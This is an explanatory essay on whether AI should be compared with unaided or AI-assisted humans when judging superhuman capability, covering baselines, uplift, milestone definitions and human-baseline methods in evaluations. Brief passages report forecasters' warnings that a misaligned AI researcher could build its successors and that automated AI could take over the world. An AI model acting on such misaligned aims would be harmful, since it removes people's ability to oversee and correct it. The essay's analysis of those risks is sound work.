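# Comparing AI with Unaided or AI-Assisted Humans When Judging Superhuman Capability

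## What is being compared when an AI is called better than humans?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long measured their systems against people. They give a system and a group of people the same tasks and treat the people's score as the human baseline. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that machine-learning researchers conventionally count a problem as "solved" once the best system, working by itself, beats that baseline. Such a system is often called "superhuman."

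Now that people can use AI themselves, whether an AI counts as better than humans depends on what help the humans may use. An AI can outscore an expert working alone and still lose to the same expert using AI tools. Commentators and developers use such comparisons to declare milestones in AI progress. Companies and legislators use them to set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. Anyone who expects people to supervise AI also needs to know whether those people can still judge its work.

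### Four performances

Take an invented test of 100 tasks, on which experts and a newly released AI obtain these results:

| Who does the tasks | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Experts without AI | 60 |
| Experts with last year's AI | 72 |
| The new AI alone | 75 |
| Experts with the new AI | 82 |

The new AI alone solves 15 more tasks than unaided experts and three more than experts with last year's AI, but seven fewer than experts using the new AI. In this test, "AI beats experts" is therefore true unless the experts use the new AI.

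"AI alone" means that the system receives no human help after its instructions. "Unaided" means that the person works without AI, but they may still use a search engine, a calculator or a reference book, and the tester has to state which. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), for example, the "human-only" participants saw a conventional mathematical program's recommendation before deciding how much stock to order. The language model in the "AI-only" condition also received that program's output.

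The comparison depends on which people are chosen as well as which tools they use. *Superhuman?*, a 2024 essay by Ethan Mollick in his newsletter One Useful Thing, uses "superhuman" for systems better than most humans, or even most experts. It also shows how much a result can depend on the comparison group. OpenAI's GPT-4 was reported to have scored at the 90th percentile on the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, but a reanalysis put it at the 69th percentile of all candidates and the 48th among those who passed.

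### Uplift and human contribution

Subtracting the invented scores from one another gives two quantities that are useful for decisions. *Uplift* is how much better people do with an AI than with the tools they had before. Experts solve 82 tasks with the new AI, so the uplift is 22 points over no AI and 10 points over last year's AI. *Human contribution* is the team's score minus the score of the same AI working alone, which is 82 minus 75, or 7 points.

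A claim about uplift should state its baseline and whether the increase is absolute or relative. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends measuring increases in harm in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone use two related terms for human–AI teams. A team shows "human augmentation" when it beats the human alone, and "human-AI synergy" when it beats both the human alone and the AI alone. Augmentation is uplift over a person without the AI. Synergy matches human contribution, the team's gain over the AI alone, only where the AI is the stronger partner. If an AI alone solved 40 tasks, unaided experts 60 and the team 65, the human contribution would be 25 tasks, but the team would solve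 only five more than the experts alone.

The two measures give opposite results in the published experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pool studies of generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, which is automated and regularly updated. They found that human-AI teams beat humans alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of the better of human and AI by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone, so the human contribution cannot be computed for the rest. Vaccaro and colleagues also caution that the experiments with such a test may differ systematically from the others.

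Suppose that a more capable model in the invented example solves 90 tasks alone, and experts who use it solve 88. Uplift over no AI has grown to 28 points, but the human contribution has fallen to minus two because the model does better without the experts. The human contribution can also be positive. In the inventory experiment, the team averaged 0.534 on the study's scale, against 0.484 for the better of human and AI alone, a gain of about 10%. However, Kulveit and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which maximizing an AI's own accuracy could lower the team's results, because people found the more complex model harder to predict.

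### Fixed and moving baselines

Evaluators have to decide whether the baseline should change as new AI is released. A *fixed baseline* includes only the tools available at a past date, or excludes generative AI altogether. A *moving baseline* includes whatever AI is publicly available at the time of the test. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, make the same distinction for risk assessments, between a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, and a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available.

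The choice of baseline can hide cumulative gains, as an invented example shows. Experts solve 60 tasks without AI, then 72, 82 and 88 with three successive models. Measured against the fixed baseline of 60, uplift rises from 12 points to 22 and then 28. Measured against the previous model each time, the second and third releases add only 10 and 6 points. If a regulator had set an alarm at 15 points of uplift, it would have gone off at the second release under the fixed baseline but never under the moving one.

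A moving baseline still makes sense because it isolates what one release changes. If criminals can already download a model that is just as capable, withholding another changes little. The risk that a model adds beyond existing tools and rival models is called marginal risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, call the general approach sensible and note that marginal risk is easier to measure than total risk. They list several possible baselines: human performance on the task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. They object to the last because small increases in risk can go unnoticed and accumulate. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the problem is worst for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because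 a developer cannot take them back after release.

As AI spreads into ordinary work, testers using a fixed baseline will find it harder to recruit experts who still work as they did in 2021, so they won't easily be able to repeat the measurement behind the score of 60. The phrase "with current AI" is also ambiguous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that it may or may not include the developer's own earlier systems.

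### Superhuman and efficient

Outside formal testing, "superhuman" often does duty for several levels of ability. Researchers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have a finer scale. It ranks a system within one domain, relative to particular people:

- *Strictly infrahuman*: the AI can do nothing that its operators cannot.
- *Infrahuman*: it is clearly weaker, but some of its moves surprise them.
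- *Par-human*: it wins some contests and loses others.
- *High-human*: it performs like an exceptionally able person.
- *Superhuman*: it always wins.
- *Efficient*: human advice no longer improves its results.
- *Strongly superhuman*: it performs far above the human range, or wins in ways that people fail to understand.
- *Optimal*: no better performance is possible.

The levels do not always come in this order. People can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so an optimal program for that game is not superhuman. A system may also be strongly superhuman but not efficient, because it still has odd weaknesses that a human master can see.

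The distinction between superhuman and efficient AI matters most for the choice of baseline. A tester can find out whether an AI is superhuman by having it compete against humans, but finding out whether it is efficient requires checking whether those humans' advice improves its performance. An AI can become efficient years after it becomes superhuman, as in chess, where people could still improve the play of programs they had no hope of beating.

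Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, gives the stricter definition. An agent is efficient relative to you if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict. Its estimates have no bias that you could correct, and you can think of no strategy that would serve its goals better than the one it chose. A busy stock market is similar, in that its prices are often wrong but seldom in a direction that an amateur can foresee. One commenter on the entry doubted that the threshold matters much, because neither the safety problem nor the economic value of a system seems to change in kind when it is crossed. In the commenter's view, the threshold marks only "how hard it is for humans to do anything useful". That difficulty is the right thing to measure when deciding whether to keep a person in a team.

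### The deference argument

A person who has an AI can always hand in its answer unchanged, so an ideal human-AI team never scores below the AI alone. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the related view that tools become part of what a person can do. They therefore see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help.

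*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) models a perfectly rational decision-maker who must submit either the human's answer or the AI's. If she must use the same source for every case, her expected score is the better of the two averages, max(E[human], E[AI]). If she can see each case and both answers before choosing, she picks the answer with the higher expected score in each case. Her overall expected score is then at least as high as before, because she can always ignore the extra information.

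Real people fall short of her, and Guo and colleagues divide the shortfall into two parts. To illustrate with the invented example, suppose that the experts, working alone, would solve four of the ten tasks that the 90-point model misses. Then both solve 56 tasks, only the AI solves 34, only the experts solve four, and neither solves six. Someone who could always tell which answer was right would score 94. The actual team overrides the AI on eight of the tasks that only one side had right. Three of the overrides correct an error and five replace a right answer with a wrong one, so the score falls from 90 to 88.

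If the team had overridden the AI just as often but chosen its cases perfectly, four overrides would have helped and four would have hurt, for a score of 90. The four points between 94 and 90 are *reliance loss*, which comes from trusting the AI too seldom or, in other cases, too often. The remaining two points are *discrimination loss*, which comes from overriding the AI in the wrong cases. Telling experts how accurate the AI is may eliminate reliance loss but does little for discrimination loss, which better explanations or stronger incentives to study each case might reduce.

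A negative human contribution does not make an AI efficient. In the same figures, the experts know four answers that the AI does not, but they do not benefit because they cannot tell those four from the rest.

The guarantee also requires the team to know whom to trust. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg studied yes-or-no questions on which each party gives a calibrated probability, meaning that its 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time. They proved that any fixed rule for combining the forecasts, unless it essentially always defers to the same party, will in some situations do worse than the less accurate of the two. Guo's ideal decision-maker avoids this problem because she knows how the human's and the AI's errors relate to each other. Real teams rarely know this, so they can either always defer to the same member, which is safe, or try to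 gain from both and risk doing worse than either would alone.

A more basic objection is that the argument is true of any machine. In *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, Garfinkel and colleagues (2017) parodied the case against superhuman AI by arguing that no machine can ever be larger than a human. One of their arguments is that a machine can never be larger than the same machine plus a human. This is true even of a jumbo jet, so it can't show whether a machine is larger than a human. The deference argument likewise holds whether the person adds seven points or nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves grant that in chess the human partner can hardly do better than defer. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to their essay, the AI Futures Project accepts that human–AI combinations blur the comparison while abilities are close, but argues that this stops mattering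 once the AI is far enough ahead. This seems right about capability, though it leaves open how far ahead is enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly teams of people with simple automated tools. The AI Futures Project replied that the ceiling on human forecasting keeps rising, from professional pundits in 1980 to individual "superforecasters" in 2010 and teams of them by 2020. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gave credence to reports that AI forecasters were earning large profits on prediction markets. Other traders on those markets can use AI too, so profiting steadily there is a harder test than beating unaided forecasters.

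If people can simply submit an AI's answers, there are only a few ways the AI can be better than humans *using this AI*. They may have misjudged when to trust it, as in the invented team that lost two points. The AI alone may also be faster or cheaper. If it needs a minute for each task and an expert needs two hours to check the result, the team cannot finish 100 tasks in a day. This limit does not apply when people use a *different* AI, because they cannot submit the answers of a system they do not have. For example, the 90-point model beats experts who use its predecessor by eight points. A useful comparison therefore specifies the AI on each side, the date, the time allowed and the budget.

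### Milestones, thresholds and oversight

For a milestone about what the machine can do, the natural score is that of the AI alone. A fixed, dated human baseline lets people compare systems from different years. If the baseline moved, it would rise from 72 to 82 to 88 in the example, and a new model could fail to pass it merely because experts had learned to use that model well. Another kind of milestone is the point at which a job no longer needs people. A score of 75 against 60 is weak evidence of that, because the experts still added seven points. To support that claim, the tester has to measure the human contribution.

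Dangerous capabilities call for a different comparison, because the threat usually comes from a person using a model. An AI that fails at a harmful task by itself may still help a novice complete the one step that would have stopped them. Kulveit and colleagues describe tests for misuse as tests of a human–AI team, and warn that studying the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk. These tests should measure uplift, or how much the AI helps the kind of person who might do the harm, because the harm is the same whether the skill came from the person or the machine. Company frameworks disagree about the baseline for measuring uplift.

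Oversight depends on whether people can find the AI's mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that control becomes much easier if AI systems are not meaningfully more capable than people with AI assistance. But the deference argument, that people can match the AI by handing in its answer, doesn't work for oversight, because an overseer who does that hasn't checked the answer. Oversight has to be measured by the share of errors that people catch with a stated kind of help, and by the number of good answers they wrongly reject. In the invented example, the 90-point model makes ten errors. The experts correct three of them but change five correct answers to wrong ones, which lowers the score to 88. An overseer who approved everything would score 90 and catch no errors.

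## Do definitions of AI milestones mean people with or without AI?

Few of the best-known definitions of AI milestones specify whether the people in the comparison may use AI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) tabulates definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do almost everything people can. Several compare the AI with "humans" and one with a "well-educated adult", but none mentions what tools those people have.

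Definitions of AI milestones differ in whether an AI must beat people at a task, replace them at a competitive cost, or keep things going after they leave. Each test raises a different question about the tools those people have.

### Beating a person

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a much-cited scale called "Levels of AGI". Their definition of AGI, which Goldfeder and colleagues quote, requires broad generality and performance "matching or exceeding human levels". The scale runs from "Emerging" (roughly equal to an unskilled adult) through "Expert" (at the 90th percentile of skilled adults) to "Superhuman" (better than everyone).

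A milestone defined by a percentile of human performance specifies which people to compare AI with, but not which tools they may use. If almost every professional translator came to use AI, the 90th percentile of translators would be the score of someone who uses AI well, so the milestone would be harder to reach even though its wording hadn't changed. To keep the standard fixed, a tester would have to test translators without AI or keep using scores from before they adopted it.

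OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The word "autonomous" means the AI must work without human help, but the definition doesn't exclude humans who use AI, and people already do much of their work with it. Goldfeder and colleagues criticize the definition on other grounds, arguing that evaluators would have to test the AI on an ever-growing set of tasks. The policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 basically met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, and called for clearer milestones.

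The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model, defines superintelligence more exactly. The AI must exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, measured in standard deviations. If the best human were four standard deviations above the median professional, a superintelligence would be twelve above.

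The median professional here is the hypothetical person who would rank in the middle if everyone who took the SAT, an American college entrance exam, had trained for the job. If the definition used actual professionals, the bar would depend on each profession's size and competence.

The definition specifies the population carefully but does not mention what tools those people have. The best clue is that the forecasters imagine the system "dropped into present day" and automating 95% of remote jobs in the United States. Many people in those jobs were already using chatbots in December 2025, so the most natural reading is a fixed baseline of people with the tools of that date.

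### Replacing a person at a competitive cost

The most widely used test of whether AI can replace people comes from surveys of AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. It asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) kept this wording. It asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

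"Unaided" describes the machines here, though a hasty reader may think it describes the humans. The glossary of AI Impacts, the research group behind the surveys, has the less ambiguous wording "AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task". Neither version specifies what tools the workers have, so a respondent could picture an accountant with a spreadsheet or one with the latest chatbot.

If the workers may use the same AI, the words "more cheaply" become decisive. By the deference argument, the machine could never do *better* than a worker who has it, but it could still be cheaper because the worker also earns a wage.

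The 2023 survey's aggregate forecast, from 1,714 answers, gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, compared with 2060 a year earlier. Respondents also forecast the "full automation of labor", the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The median for that was 2116, as the AI Futures Project notes. Both questions compare machines with human workers, yet asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date by 69 years. Because the answers are this sensitive to wording, we can't tell from the surveys whether respondents had in mind workers with or without AI.

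The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses the same initials, HLMI, for an easier milestone: "human-level machine intelligence", or AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. This definition leaves out physical tasks and the cost condition. Forecasters in the group's 2025 survey gave a median date of 2030, but they were different people answering two years later, so the new definition explains only part of the gap.

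AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about rapid AI progress, sets the bar for a "superhuman coder" so high that the human's use of AI hardly matters until it makes the human much faster. Using 5% of its computing budget, a company could run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as "the company's best engineer". If AI doubled that engineer's speed, the agents would still be 15 times as fast, but they would be only 1.5 times as fast if AI sped the engineer up by a factor of 20.

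### Removing the people

A removal test measures how much the output of people and AI working together would fall if the people left. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, uses one to define the full automation of AI research and development. AI research would count as fully automated if firing all the technical staff at the leading AI company would slow its technical progress by less than 25%, a threshold that Cotra calls arbitrary. The baseline is the company's actual staff working with the best AI they have at the time, so it changes as AI improves.

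Cotra writes that removing the people from any major sector of the economy has always cut its output by 100%. In farming, her example, giving up tractors and other machines would probably reduce yields by well over 90%. But if no human could do any farm work, the machines would sit idle and people would starve, just as they would have in the year 1000. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other, so machines can account for most of a sector's productivity while people remain indispensable to it.

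Cotra names three points at which this would change. Machines reach *adequacy* when they can produce anything without people, however slowly. They reach *parity* when removing the AI would slow a sector more than removing the people would. At *supremacy*, removing the people would increase output. Chess has already reached supremacy for anyone who wants to win the most games per dollar, because a human partner only adds cost.

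Parity compares AI with unaided people, even though Cotra describes it in terms of removing people from a team with AI. Let T be the output of people and AI together, A the output of the AI alone, and H the output of people without AI. Removing the people reduces output by T − A, and removing the AI reduces it by T − H. Parity requires that removing the AI cause the larger loss, so T − H > T − A, which simplifies to A > H.

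| Milestone | Condition | People in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | A > 0 | None |
| Parity | A > H | Without AI |
| Full automation (25% mark) | A > 0.75 × T | With AI |
| Supremacy | A > T | With AI |

In the earlier invented test, the experts alone scored 60 (H), the AI alone scored 75 (A), and the team scored 82 (T). Removing the experts reduces the team's output by about 9%, and removing the AI reduces it by about 27%. This AI has passed parity and the 25% mark but has not reached supremacy, which would require the experts to lower the team's output.

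A real company is harder to automate than a test, because nobody gives it a list of 100 tasks. If the AI cannot decide what to do next or recover from its own mistakes, work may stop. In April 2026, Cotra expected AI research to stop within weeks without humans. She was not certain, since tens of thousands of agents writing poor code might still advance the field a little over several years. She also doubted that anyone would notice when AI first reached adequacy, because no company would hand over its research to systems that could barely do it.

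The AI Futures Project's current milestones require AI to match humans. An "Automated Coder" is an AI that, using 5% of a project's computing power, is as productive as "only human coders with no AIs". The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

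The group's next milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", compares AI with more capable humans, who still have no AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's top human researchers "with no AIs".

Real companies can keep both their staff and their AI. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that Automated Coder would arrive when AI makes human engineers about 20 times as fast at coding, though the group's full model gives 32 times. On the first figure, the AI alone would code as fast as engineers without AI, and the two together would code 20 times as fast as either alone. Laying off the engineers would therefore cut coding output by 95%.

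For example, suppose a job takes an engineer 100 hours alone. With AI, the engineer can finish in about five hours, 20 times as fast, because the AI does 95 hours' worth of the work almost instantly and leaves only the hardest five hours to the engineer. Without the engineer, the AI gets stuck on the hard part and takes 100 hours to work through it. The AI alone is then about as fast as the unaided engineer, but much slower than the engineer with AI.

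The AI Futures Project nevertheless describes an Automated Coder as replacing a project's entire coding staff, and a Superhuman AI Researcher as making all human researchers obsolete. Based on the definitions alone, these descriptions are true only of staff who do not use AI. The 95% figure also applies only to coding. AI research also needs computing power for experiments, so a large fall in coding output would cause a smaller fall in overall progress. This may be why Cotra places her 25% mark only somewhat beyond parity.

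### A stable yardstick

The main reason to compare AI with people working without it is that those people's abilities change little from year to year. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, moved his median date for the Automated Coder milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Because the milestone's definition excludes AI use by the human coders, the new date reflects what he had learned about AI progress, not a change in the coders' tools.

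An unaided baseline also gives earlier warning, which matters because some of the consequences arrive while people are still contributing. Cotra expects that when AI reaches parity with people in AI research, the equivalent of millions of researchers will be at work, instead of today's thousands, and progress will speed up enormously. People would probably still be better than AI at many important subtasks, so anyone waiting for them to stop contributing would miss the start of the acceleration.

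A definition has these advantages only if it excludes AI, and the one in the researcher surveys does not. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. If the 2023 respondents pictured workers who used it, they were judging a harder milestone than the 2022 respondents were. The 13-year fall in the forecast would then understate how much researchers' expectations of AI had changed.

### The real competitor

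In the labor market, AI competes with people who can use AI themselves. An employer choosing between AI alone and a worker who uses AI will usually keep the worker as long as they add more value than they cost. An AI can therefore outperform unaided workers without making any of them redundant.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that no milestone companies reach in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects jobs to change radically and hopes for a human–AI "co-superintelligence". Cotra, by contrast, guessed in April that supremacy in AI research would follow parity within about a year. If she is right, people who use AI will keep their advantage over AI alone only briefly. Narayanan says that his view of AI as a normal technology holds unless there is something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Much of their disagreement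 is therefore about whether and when that will happen.

Even so, jobs may disappear before people as a whole are no longer needed. The removal test takes everyone away at once, whereas companies dismiss some of their staff. If AI makes engineers 20 times as fast, a company with a limited amount of coding to do could dismiss most of them and still depend heavily on the rest. A milestone for employment would have to measure how many people a company still needs, not just whether it needs any.

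In a war, too, the opponent will use whatever AI it has, so an automated force that could defeat soldiers without AI might still lose to soldiers with it. Cotra's most drastic prediction is about supremacy in AI production, which covers chip factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. By then, she writes, every country would rely entirely on an automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to. This claim should be judged against people with AI, because it holds only if people can no longer affect the result even with AI's help.

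### How the baseline moves the date

The Automated Coder definition can give rough dates for the different baselines. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI made engineers twice as fast at coding. The gain, which is the speed-up minus one, was doubling every five months. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19 for the speed-up to rise from 2 times to the 20 times associated with Automated Coder. At that rate, this takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

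Suppose the engineers are allowed to use AI. The forecast does not include growth in the AI's output when it works alone, so this example assumes that output also doubles every five months after May 2028.

| Engineers in the comparison | Output the AI alone must match | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1 | May 2028 |
| With the AI of August 2026 | 2 | October 2028 |
| With the AI of May 2028 | 20 | March 2030 |
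| With the latest AI | Keeps rising | Later, or never |

The last row has no date because the engineers improve with every AI release. To catch up with them, the AI working alone has to improve faster than the engineers and AI working together.

The starting date in this example is probably too late. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that even the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also wrote that new evidence from Anthropic pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. Faster progress would also shorten the gaps between the dates. If the output of the AI alone doubled every two months, it would close the 20-fold gap in about nine months instead of 22.

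The most urgent decision that depends on these dates is whether to slow down AI development. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They warn that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. They also think China could probably steal the training recipe. These dangers could arise while human researchers are still useful, so a government that waited for AI to outperform AI-assisted people could act too late.

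A company planning its workforce would make the opposite mistake if it relied on the unaided date. In the example, it would lose 95% of its coding output if it dismissed all the engineers in May 2028.

Governments may also want to know how long AI will depend on people. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra applies the removal test to the whole economy and asks when AI could sustain itself with no humans. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, and that AI would have to reach this point before it could wipe out humanity completely. But she expects weaker milestones to be more directly relevant to policy, such as those based on how many people a given population of AIs would need to keep it running, and whether those people would need their own expertise or could simply follow the AIs' instructions.

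## What help do people get when they are tested against AI?

Anyone who tests people against AI has to decide whether participants may use a search engine or a chatbot, even if the definition of superhuman capability doesn't specify which tools people have. Published reports often omit even simpler details.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, drew up a checklist based on how psychologists, economists and political scientists measure differences between groups of people. They used it to review 115 human baselines from tests of foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. They concluded that most of the comparisons weren't very trustworthy. Many studies tested too few people, and in others the people and the AI were doing different tasks.

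The same task can test different skills when the AI and the person have different tools. If the AI can run code and the person has only a pencil, long multiplication tests the AI's programming and the person's arithmetic. Giving the person a chatbot changes the task even more, because they may spend the time checking its answer instead of working out their own.

*HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle both pictures and text. Forty-nine of the reports gave a human baseline, but only one stated how long participants had, and only one stated the screen resolution. The audit's table has no separate entry for use of AI or other tools, so readers can't tell how many of the 49 groups worked unaided.

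Reporting standards could close some of these gaps. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for tests of whether a model has dangerous abilities in chemistry or biology. Under this standard, developers who use a human baseline should describe the participants and how they were recruited, give statistics on their scores, and explain how the human test differed from the AI's and how human performance was elicited. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison.

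A developer who followed these rules would have to disclose that the AI had tools the people lacked. However, the summary checklist has no separate question about whether the people could use AI. Adding one would be easy, and it should also cover how the testers enforced their rule on AI use. Companies' reports fall short even on the existing questions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI companies' model reports with the standard and found noticeable gaps, including in how they described test conditions.

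### Four sets of rules

Some reports describe their test conditions well enough to compare. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) gave doctors and AI the same difficult medical cases. The research group Epoch AI held a contest in 2025 on problems from FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used professionals' results on two of METR's task sets, HCAST and RE-Bench. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared experts and models at designing machine-learning experiments.

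| Test | People could use | People could not use | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | Answers and test results from a simulated case | Any outside resource | Average doctor |
| Mathematics contest | Internet, their own code, teammates | Generative AI, people outside the team | Average team, or all teams combined |
| Software tasks (HCAST) | The same computing environment as the AI | Disallowed AI tools | Typical time of successful attempts |
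| Research tasks (RE-Bench) | AI tools | No AI ban reported | Average score after about eight hours |
| Experiment design | Internet, an AI that writes and runs the code | AI for designing or interpreting experiments | Best attempt at each task |

The doctors had the least help and trailed AI by the widest margin. Microsoft's researchers turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. A doctor or an AI started with a short description of the patient, asked a language model with the case file for details and test results, and then gave a final diagnosis. The 21 doctors, who had a median of 12 years' experience, got 19.9% right on the 56 most recent cases. On the full set, OpenAI's o3 model got 78.6% right, and a Microsoft system that uses a model to simulate a panel of five doctors got up to 85.5%.

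Nori and colleagues banned outside resources partly because the cases are online, so a search could turn up the answer. They also wanted to measure the doctors' own ability, not that of any AI they might consult. Any fair test has to stop people from looking up the answer, but this rule also excluded textbooks, which almost certainly did not contain the newest cases. The researchers acknowledge that doctors normally consult colleagues, medical records, textbooks and even chatbots. All 21 doctors were generalists, who in practice might have referred the harder cases to specialists.

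A textbook probably wouldn't have closed a gap of almost 60 points, since even the best doctor scored only 41%. A doctor with access to o3 could have closed it by submitting o3's answers, though people with access to a strong model often fail to match it. The result is therefore good evidence that AI can far outperform a generalist working from memory, but much weaker evidence that it can outperform a hospital. Nori and colleagues ask whether the right comparison is with an individual doctor or with a team of generalists and specialists.

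People had far more help in the mathematics contest. About 40 strong mathematicians, divided into eight teams, had 4.5 hours to solve 23 problems. The average team solved 19% and OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, a difference of less than one problem. If a problem counts as solved when any team solved it, the human score rises to about 35%, or eight problems.

Epoch AI considered the combined score too generous to the humans because it counted eight human attempts and only one by the AI. It considered the average too harsh because no team had an expert in each of the four advanced subjects. It judged that a fair human score for the contest was between 20% and 30%, which puts o4-mini near the bottom of the human range.

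The time limit may have mattered as much as the ban on AI. Each team of four or five people had less than one person-hour per problem, and survey respondents spent an average of about 40 minutes on just their favorite problem. The AI took 5 to 20 minutes per problem. Epoch AI thought the teams might have done substantially better with more time.

If the teams could have used o4-mini, its correct answers would not have raised their combined score, because it solved only problems that at least one team also solved. But an average team could have matched o4-mini by submitting the model's answers, and beaten it by correcting one wrong answer.

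METR measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. Kwa and colleagues timed professionals on each task and then estimated the model's *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For o3, this was about 110 minutes.

METR's rules on AI differed between the two sets of tasks. For HCAST, METR recorded participants' screens and voices to catch cheating, and threw out attempts that used disallowed AI tools. For RE-Bench, a set of seven eight-hour research tasks, participants had access to AI tools, which Kwa and colleagues note may have raised the human scores.

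When the people have AI, a model's measured time horizon falls. The formula for the probability that a model succeeds at a task is

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the time people take, h is the model's time horizon, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when h and t are the same. Only the ratio of h to t matters. If AI let people finish every task in half the time, each t would halve, and the estimate of h would halve too, although the model hadn't changed. RE-Bench tasks keep a fixed length of eight hours, and the average human score becomes the pass mark. There, AI help for the people raises the mark that the model has to reach.

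If AI sped participants up by a constant factor, every model's time horizon would fall by that factor, but the trend would not change. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If participants always had the latest AI, and their speed with it also doubled every seven months, the measured time horizon would stay flat while the models kept improving. This is a good reason for METR not to let participants use AI.

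The choice of people can matter even more than their tools. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real problems from METR's code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. METR (2026) later noted that different conventions for measuring human times could change time horizons by a factor of more than 1.25, and that top engineers would be faster than its participants.

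The way participants are paid also affects their results. METR paid people to spend up to eight hours on a task, but their time horizon, calculated the same way as a model's, was only about 1.5 hours, which is shorter than o3's. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

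Jaffe and Sherburn allowed AI for one part of the job and banned it from another. They wanted to measure "experimental research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. The expert or model being tested described an experiment in words, and a separate AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and ran it. Experts and models had the same agent and budget of 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. This prevented slow programming from holding back someone with good ideas.

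The score is the computing time the best expert needs to reach a result, divided by the time the model needs to reach the same result. If the expert needs 40 hours on the chip and the model needs 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost about a thirtieth of what the experts' attempts cost on average.

Jaffe and Sherburn also set a demanding human standard. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading the relevant research before starting. At least two experts tried each task, and they counted only the best attempt, whereas each model's score was an average over six attempts. The model's lead would probably have been larger if they had used the average expert score, as Epoch AI used the average team score.

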